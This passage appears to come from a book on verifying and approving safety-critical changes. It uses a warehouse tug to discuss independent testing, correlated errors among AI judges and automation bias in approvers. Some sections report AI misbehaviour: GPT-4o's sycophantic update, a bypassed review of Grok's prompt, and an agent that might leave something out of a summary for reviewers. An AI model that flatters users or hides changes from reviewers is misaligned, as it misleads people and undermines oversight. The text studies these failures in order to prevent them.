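Revision 3 narrowly fails the limit of 1 miss per 1,000. It would have passed with 20 misses, so the staff who want fewer false stops might ask for another run. But if the true rate is 1.1 per 1,000, a new run with a different seed has nearly a 40% chance of passing. Three more runs would probably include at least one pass, even though the tug would be no safer.

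Choosing easier crossings would also change the result. With 4,000 crossings in poor light instead of 5,000, revision 3 would miss about 19 people and pass. The engineer therefore has to set the mix of crossings before the run and be able to justify it.

Most of the additional misses are in poor light, so the supervisor files revision 4, which supersedes revision 3 and uses a threshold of 0.70 only when the tug's light sensor indicates daylight. The rule that selects the threshold is a new configuration item, so the engineer repeats the impact analysis and finds a new hazard. If the sensor fails and always indicates daylight, the tug will behave as it did under revision 3.

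The edit invalidated the earlier test results. In a new replay, 58 of the 126 false stops remain, or 29 per 1,000 hours, which still meets the target of 31 or fewer. In the simulation, revision 4 misses 8 people. Allowing for chance, the simulated rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.8 per 1,000, which is also within the limit. Revision 4 may proceed to independent verification.

Revision 4 is still only a proposal. The supervisor chose the daylight rule after seeing where revision 3 failed, and the engineer then tested the rule on the same crossings, so revision 4 may suit those crossings better than it suits the warehouse. The simulated light sensor also never made a mistake. The 8 misses are within the limit but are twice as many as under B12. No simulation can determine whether fewer false stops are worth that increase, so the approver decides. The engineer attaches the results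 to revision 4 and sends it to the verifiers, while the tug continues to brake at 0.60 in all lighting.

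## Having the change verified by people who did not make it

Revision 4 of P31 did well in simulation, but its developers ran all of those tests. Verifiers who had no part in developing it now check it against the safety engineer's limit of 1 missed person per 1,000 crossings.

### What makes a check independent

The engineering association IEEE (2025) publishes the main standard for this work, IEEE 1012, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NRC's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorsed the 2004 edition, with some exceptions, for safety software in nuclear power plants.

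National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of NASA's Space Shuttle software, describes three parts of independence. Technical independence means the verifiers did not help to develop the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. Managerial independence means they work for a separate organisation and decide what to test, how and when. Financial independence means the developers do not control the verifiers' budget, so they cannot stop an unwelcome test by cutting its funding.

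A team can be independent in one respect but not in another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director instead of the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided some of the office's funding. The chapter therefore classifies the office as managerially but not financially independent.

More separation between verifiers and developers isn't always better. The US Air Force told the review committee that findings took longer to arrive the further the verifiers were from the developers' daily work. The US Navy accepted that delay for its Trident submarine software, which one laboratory wrote and another verified. A cheaper option is a team in the same company that reports to different managers. Its members already know the system, but they share the company's habits and may feel pressure from colleagues.

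The warehouse uses this cheaper form. It also considers the independence of methods, data and tools separately, because two people who have never met can still run the same flawed test.

| Part | Arrangement for the tug | What sharing it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two engineers who did not work on P31 | A wrong assumption in the design |
| Management | They report to the company's head of safety | Pressure to pass the change before a busy season |
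| Money | The safety department pays | A test that someone cut short |
| Methods | Real crossings on a closed floor | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Data | Crossings the developers have never seen | A rule that works only for familiar cases |
| Tools | Separate cameras measure each stop | Faults in the tug's own log |

Separate tools are sometimes impractical. For example, the verifiers have to use the tug's real detector because it is part of what they are testing. For shared test equipment, the National Academies chapter recommends extra checks to make sure it doesn't mask errors.

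### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Four checks would let very few faults through if their misses were independent, but separate people often make the same mistakes. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested the idea that a system could run several separately written programs and trust the majority result.

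Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million tests. Every version passed more than 99% of the million tests, and six passed all of them.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. In one case, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student checked for only one of the two angles. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry rather than to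 the specification, so even a perfect specification might not have prevented it.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems and did not mean that multiple versions were useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment anyway, and the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to coding agents from five suppliers or projects, in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million new tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains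 three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different language or agent often didn't help.

Majority voting still improved reliability. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so the typical gain was smaller than these figures suggest. The worst group still failed 419 times. Voting corrects a mistake made by only one of the three programs, but not one that two of them share.

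In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

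### One language model checking another

Many teams now use one language model to check another's work. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the checker will approve wrong answers that it would also have given.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency with multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

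These shared errors make a panel of *k* judges equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

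Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together therefore provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

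Greater independence does not guarantee a more accurate vote, either. When the researchers combined frontier models with much weaker ones, the panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

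These studies involve choosing between answers, whereas a verifier usually has to find faults that nobody has pointed out. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) comes closer to that task. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left 43% undetected. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study has a single author, and some of its records are incomplete.

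Using a different method can help more than adding another opinion. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), researchers at IBM found that language model judges detected about 45–63% of the errors in 100 generated programs in COBOL, an old business language. They then gave the judges hints from a conventional code-analysis program, and the best combination detected up to 74%.

A model reviewer is worth having because it may find a fault that people overlooked. A review that finds no fault is much weaker evidence than one that does, even when three reviewers agree that a change is safe. A team can measure how much weaker by planting known faults and counting how many every reviewer misses.

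### How a test set wears out

A test set can lose its independence through use, even if nobody changes it. Suppose the verifiers test the tug on a fixed list of crossings, and it misses a person in a grey coat in one of them. They tell the developers, who adjust the threshold until the tug brakes in that crossing. The tug then passes the same list, but because the developers fitted the change to that list, the pass no longer shows how reliably the tug brakes for people who are not on it.

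The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that a test set can never be a true test set again once information from it has reached the developer. An overall score is enough information to have this effect, even if the developer never sees the individual cases, because it can guide the next attempt.

The possible error grows quickly when developers use each result to choose the next version. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if developers choose *k* models without looking at the *n* test cases, the errors in the measured scores are on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If they adapt to the results, the bias can reach about √(*k* / *n*). For 100 models and 10,000 test cases, the two errors are roughly 2 and 10 percentage points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the test's statistical guarantee becomes meaningless as the number of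 uses approaches the number of test cases.

The 10-point figure is a worst case. Popular public benchmarks have held up better than the theory allows, despite years of heavy use. The 2019 paper explains this partly by how similar the tested models are, so a hundred models don't give developers a hundred separate chances to exploit the test. This is reassuring for comparing research models, but a team that edits a prompt after every failed test is adapting to the test much more directly.

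The simplest remedy is to use a new test set for every attempt, but this requires a lot of data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of test cases needed for *T* successive versions as *T* ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the permitted error in each score and δ is the chance that at least one score's error exceeds ε. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, one version needs about 4,600 cases and ten need about 75,000.

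Teams can make a test set last longer by limiting what the developers learn from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a procedure that restricts how much each answer reveals about the test data. A team can also give used test sets to the developers for their own tests. In the warehouse, crossing 2,114 would be useful in the simulator, as long as the verifiers never count it again.

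### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which Claude models write and edit software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models, whose weights had not changed. The three changes made the product worse despite passing many checks.

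| Change | In service | Reason | What the checks found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long periods of thinking made the screen appear frozen | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption of old sessions | No fault |
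| Prompt limiting the length of the model's text | 16 April to 20 April | The new Opus 4.7 model was wordy | No decline over several weeks |

The lower default effort setting made the model think less before answering unless the user changed it. People soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium, so the company restored the higher default.

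The second change was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made some customers reach their usage limits faster.

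This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole product, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's staff. After the complaints began, the company still needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's evaluations showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

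Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The first two changes were both in service from 26 March to 7 April, so a complaint in that period that Claude "feels worse" could have been caused by either. Neither staff use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

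InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, a customer, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match. Her audit probably caught something the company's tests had missed because it used different people, data and methods.

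Anthropic announced several new controls:

- more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public
- its automated code reviewer will have access to more of the surrounding code
- every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model
- engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines, with new tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes
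- changes meant for one model will apply only to that model
- any change that might reduce intelligence will have a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.

### Was the problem coverage or independence?

Checks can miss a fault because none of them tests the conditions in which it appears (a failure of coverage) or because something they share hides it from all of them (a failure of independence). Adding a test condition fixes a failure of coverage, but fixing a failure of independence requires different people, data, methods or tools.

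In the case of the length limit, the original evaluations seem to have missed the drop because they did not cover whatever the broader set measured. Engineers saw the drop once they ran that set.

An evaluation needs enough tasks as well as a broad range of them. Suppose a model completes 70% of coding tasks and a new prompt reduces this to 67%. With 200 separate tasks for each prompt, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, too large to detect the drop reliably. To detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 3,700 tasks for each prompt. Running both prompts on the same tasks would reduce the number of tasks needed. Anthropic does not give the size of its evaluations, so it is unclear whether size was part of the problem.

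The memory bug involved both kinds of failure. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which the tests evidently didn't cover well. Anthropic called this a corner case, but it was ordinary for some customers. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the account, had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in recent ones.

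But a different set-up also hid the bug inside Anthropic. An internal experiment with message handling made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the software displayed the model's thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Asking more employees to try the product would have helped little, because most would have had the same set-up.

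The code reviewers may have lacked information too. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the relevant code repositories, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The better model clearly helped, but Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra code. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that model judges miss defects when they can't see the evidence. It also warns against letting software act automatically on their reports, because acting on false alarms can introduce new defects.

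Lowering the reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake. InfoQ writes that Anthropic's tests failed to catch all three problems, but those tests had measured a small loss of intelligence from this change. The company knew about the trade-off and misjudged what its users would prefer, which more verification would not necessarily have prevented.

### How many crossings the tug needs

The verifiers test the tug on a closed floor, with a padded dummy that moves into its path on a motorised rail. Before they start, they need to decide how many crossings are enough.

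If the tug misses exactly 1 person per 1,000 crossings, its chance of braking in time at each crossing is 0.999. Its chance of getting through *n* crossings without a miss is 0.999ⁿ.

| Crossings | Chance of no misses at a true rate of 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,995 | 5% |
| 3,688 | 2.5% |

A tug right at the limit would complete 1,000 crossings cleanly more than a third of the time, so a clean run of that length is weaker evidence than it seems.

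The verifiers allow P31 at most two attempts, and they want the chance of wrongly passing a tug that is at or above the limit to be no more than 5% overall. Each attempt therefore gets half of that, 2.5%, which corresponds to 97.5% confidence. They solve 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.025:

*n* ≥ ln 0.025 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,687.03

A pass requires 3,688 crossings without a miss. At one crossing a minute, this takes about 61 hours, or nearly eight working days.

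The cap of two attempts must apply to the idea, not only to the proposal number. If P31 fails twice, nobody should be able to refile the same change as P33 and get two more attempts. With ten attempts at 97.5% confidence, a tug exactly at the test limit would pass at least once about 22% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the crossings are independent. Suppose the verifiers save time by repeating each arrangement of dummy, clothing, corner and light eight times. If the correlation between repeats is 0.1, the formula for judges gives an effective 3,688 / (1 + 7 × 0.1) ≈ 2,170 crossings. A tug at the limit would then pass roughly 11% of the time instead of 2.5%. The verifiers therefore draw a new arrangement at random for each crossing. A quarter of the crossings are in poor light, as in the simulation, and half involve heavy carts.

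Before they begin, they raise the threshold to 0.95 on purpose and check that their cameras record the resulting misses. Without this step, a run with no recorded misses could mean that the cameras weren't working.

### Revision 4 is not shown to meet the limit

In the first attempt, revision 4 misses the dummy once in 3,688 crossings. The miss happens in daylight, in front of a grey rack, where the detector's confidence stays between 0.65 and 0.70 until it is too late to stop.

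One miss in 3,688 is a rate of about 0.27 per 1,000. This is well below the limit, but a tug with a much higher true rate could easily have produced the same result. At 97.5% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per 1,000, since a tug with that rate would have one miss or none in 2.5% of such tests. The verifiers therefore record that the test does not show whether revision 4 meets the limit.

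The test would also often fail safe tugs. In simulation, revision 4 missed 0.4 people per 1,000 crossings. If that was its true rate, its chance of passing was 0.9996³⁶⁸⁸ ≈ 23%. Even B12, with a simulated rate of 0.2, would have passed only 48% of the time.

A larger test would be less likely to reject a good change. With about 15,800 crossings and up to 8 misses allowed, a tug at the limit would still pass only 2.5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.4 would pass 81% of the time. But the test would take about 33 working days instead of 8. The company accepted the shorter test's higher risk of rejecting a good change because the tug already works under B12. If B12 were dangerous and P31 were the repair, rejecting a good change would do much more harm, and the longer test would make more sense.

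Someone suggests adding crossings to the first attempt. One miss would be acceptable in about 5,570 crossings, so the tug would need another 1,882 without a miss. The verifiers refuse because they would be adding crossings only in response to a disappointing result. For a tug at the limit, this second chance would raise the probability of passing the first attempt from 2.5% to about 3.9%. They could have extended the attempt if they had planned to and allowed for it in the calculation.

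### Revision 5 goes back through the earlier gates

The supervisor files revision 5, which uses a threshold of 0.65 in daylight and keeps 0.60 in poor light. All the results for revision 4 lapse, even though the edit looks small, because any modified software may contain new errors. NRC's *Test Documentation for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013) requires retesting after a correction for the same reason.

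The engineer repeats the impact analysis. If the detector reaches a confidence of 0.65 about 5.5 m from a person, a tug with heavy carts stops about 0.8 m away. Revision 4 would have left 0.3 m, and B12 leaves 1.3 m. A light sensor that always indicates daylight is still a hazard, though the tug would then use 0.65 in poor light instead of 0.70.

The engineer can reuse the same 20,000 crossings in the simulator, because this is the developers' own test and they want to compare revisions.

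| | B12 | Revision 4 | Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in daylight | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Threshold in poor light | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Missed in 20,000 simulated crossings | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| False stops remaining in the replay | 126 | 58 | 80 |

The extra caution reduces the benefit. In the replay, false stops fall from 126 to 80, or from 63 to 40 per 1,000 operating hours. This 37% reduction misses P31's original target of at least half. The supervisor lowers the expected reduction to at least a third and leaves the original target visible in the record. She can do this because the approver will judge whether the smaller benefit is still worthwhile. She can't change the limit on missed people, which belongs to the safety engineer.

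The verifiers draw 3,688 new crossings for the second attempt. They don't reuse the crossing in front of the grey rack because it influenced the choice of 0.65. This time the tug brakes for the dummy in every crossing, and revision 5 passes.

Revision 5's run without a miss supports the claim that the verifiers set out to test, that the tug misses at most 1 person per 1,000 crossings of the kind they staged. Those crossings did not include groups of people or a dirty lens. The result does not prove that revision 5 is safer than revision 4, because the difference between one miss and none is too small to separate them. Luck may also have played a part, since revision 5 had only about a 40% chance of a run without a miss if the simulated rate of 0.25 per 1,000 is correct.

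The verifiers send the approver the results of both attempts, including the failure of revision 4. An approver who saw only the successful run would not know that it was the second attempt, or that the developers had adjusted the threshold after the first.

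## Deciding: what the human approver adds and how approval fails

Revision 5 of P31 has passed three gates, and the tug still runs B12. The tests estimate how many false stops the change would avoid and how many more people the tug would fail to detect. Someone still has to decide whether the company should accept the additional missed detections to avoid those false stops. Because the impact analysis could not show that the added risk was minimal, that decision goes to the company's head of safety instead of the warehouse's managers.

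### What the tests leave open

In the replay, revision 5 avoids 46 false stops per 2,000 operating hours. In simulation, it misses one more person than B12 per 20,000 crossings. The head of safety can't compare these figures directly, because one is per operating hour and the other is per crossing. She can convert them using the log, which implies at least 37,000 hours per 1,000 crossings, so 20,000 crossings would take about 740,000 hours. A single tug running 250 hours a month would need almost 250 years to reach that total.

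In that time, the change would avoid about 17,000 false stops and miss one more person, who might or might not be hurt. For one tug, this sounds like a good trade. If the company ran 100 tugs, it would have one extra miss about every two and a half years.

The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on a difference of one simulated person. At 97.5% confidence, the true increase could be as high as about 5.6 extra misses per 20,000 crossings, or one in roughly 44 years of driving by a single tug. If the simulator makes people too easy to detect, the increase could be even larger.

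The benefit is modest. If a worker needs ten minutes to walk to the tug, check the aisle and restart it, avoiding 46 stops saves just under eight hours of work over eight months. Cleaners and visiting drivers also take the risk because they cross the same aisles, but they save no time because they never have to restart the tug.

The decision may depend on who makes it. The warehouse manager gains from a smoother shift and may accept too much risk. The head of safety will be blamed for a collision and get little credit for avoided stops, so she may refuse too much. The company therefore asks the manager to explain the benefit in writing and leaves the decision to the head of safety. She can decide for this site, but a change to every tug in the company would go to the directors.

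### The approver's papers

| What she needs | What she receives for revision 5 |
|---|---|
| Difference from the baseline | Daylight threshold of 0.65 instead of 0.60; a new rule that selects the threshold from the light sensor |
| Impact analysis | With heavy carts, the tug stops about 0.8 m from a person instead of 1.3 m; a faulty sensor could apply the daylight threshold in poor light |
| Simulation | 5 people missed in 20,000 crossings, against 4 for B12; revision 3 failed with 22 |
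| Independent verification | Revision 4 missed once in 3,688 crossings and did not pass; revision 5 had no misses in 3,688 |
| Changed targets | The supervisor lowered the expected cut in false stops from a half to a third |
| Disagreement | One verifier wanted the longer test of about 15,800 crossings |
| Unknowns | Groups of people, a dirty lens, how staff will react to a smaller gap |
| Way back | A technician can reload B12 |
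| Options | Reject, return to the author, approve for trial, adopt |

As in the impact analysis, the first row should come from comparing the two configurations, not from the author's summary. An AI agent that writes the summary may even leave something out deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use a harmless-looking summary to exploit a reviewer's trust in automation.

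The last row is there because a form with only an "approve" button makes any other answer look like obstruction. But the approver shouldn't edit the values herself. If she changed the threshold to 0.63 as a compromise, she would create a new revision with no test results. She can send the proposal back with that suggestion, or limit where and for how long revision 5 runs.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

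OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to launch it.

The update combined several candidate changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, reward signals score the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

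Changes that look fine separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 5 points above a flattering one, and two changes each add 3 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 2 points with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer leads by 1, so training pushes the model towards it.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

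| Evidence | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of tasks | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | People can like flattery |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody specifically named flattery as the problem |

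OpenAI had discussed the risk of this behaviour, usually called sycophancy, and its published principles discouraged it. But none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

Training had taught the model to earn users' approval, and the A/B test then measured whether users approved. The test therefore had the same blind spot as the new reward and did not independently support the update. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. In ChatGPT, the users who rated answers had also written the prompts.

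The only evidence against the update therefore came from the testers, and it was vague. Some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective remarks. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that researchers habitually trust a measurement over a gut feeling. He adds that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe.

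OpenAI may also have had a warning from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The April update didn't cause those conversations, since it came later, but they were a reason to ask whether a more agreeable model would make them more common.

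OpenAI watched the new version for two days after the release and, based on what it saw, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the new version reached a very large number of people in just a few days.

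OpenAI then changed its approval rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, can block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

This addresses the mistake, but not every feeling of unease should stop a launch. If ten testers each have a 10% chance of disliking a good model, at least one will object about 65% of the time. A better response to a vague objection is to wait a few days and turn it into a test. The testers could have collected the conversations that felt wrong, and other people could have compared the old and new models' answers without knowing which was which. OpenAI's account mentions only launching or withholding the model.

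### Grok: an approval step that someone bypassed

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok then started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and said someone had "circumvented" the existing review process for prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI restored the earlier prompt.

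Something similar had happened three months earlier, in February, when someone added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

By May, xAI required review of prompt changes, but at least one person could still change the live prompt without it. The company did not disclose who did it or how. It said it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees can't modify them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the added checks would prevent another unapproved change. Publication and monitoring help people notice one after it has taken effect, which is still useful because users were the first to spot the February instruction.

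The most reliable check is to have the live system block any prompt whose digest doesn't match the approved baseline or a recorded trial. Most organisations will want an emergency account that can override this, but each use of it should alert someone other than the person using it. An organisation can easily test whether its approval step works by asking an engineer to try changing one harmless word in the live prompt without approval.

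Enforcement does not stop bad changes that the people in charge want. In July 2025, users accused Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Locking the prompt would not have improved that instruction, whatever review it went through.

### How carefully people check

An approver can also have the authority, read the papers, and still miss the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were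 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment used a simulated product with many errors, so the figures don't transfer directly to a hospital, let alone a warehouse.

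Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough protection against its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the whole effect came from those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

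Better information can help approvers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians in a similar way. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain may be small. For the tug, the equivalent would be to print the simulator's latest result alongside a record of how well it predicted earlier changes.

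These participants were all diagnosing patients, not approving configurations. More direct evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, once per session, replaced a request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

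The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The study supports a feature that Anthropic was promoting, and the testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs. Approvers protecting their own code might be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful than the testers were late in a session to be a dependable safeguard.

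Users behave differently when Claude Code presents plans for approval, and reject 39% of them. Some rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan is also more like a change proposal than a single command is, because it describes the work before it starts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

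The content of a request matters as well as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. "Threshold from 0.60 to 0.65" is just as uninformative to an approver who doesn't know that the change will make a tug with heavy carts stop half a metre closer to a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames designers who build agents to show their own processing instead of the information a supervisor needs.

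The obvious remedy is to ask for fewer decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. An organisation can do the same with configuration changes by approving some kinds in advance.

### The case against approval boards

Many software engineers doubt that outside approval prevents failures. Their main evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that external approval, such as review by an IT department's change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes), slowed delivery, and that the researchers found no evidence linking more formal review to a lower rate of failed changes. Slow approval also leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are riskier. *Change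 Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article by the software vendor Octopus Deploy, quotes a similar result from the book *Accelerate*, based on surveys from 2014 to 2017.

Figures from British finance also cast doubt on how well approval boards work. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, covers more than a million changes that firms made to their live systems in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

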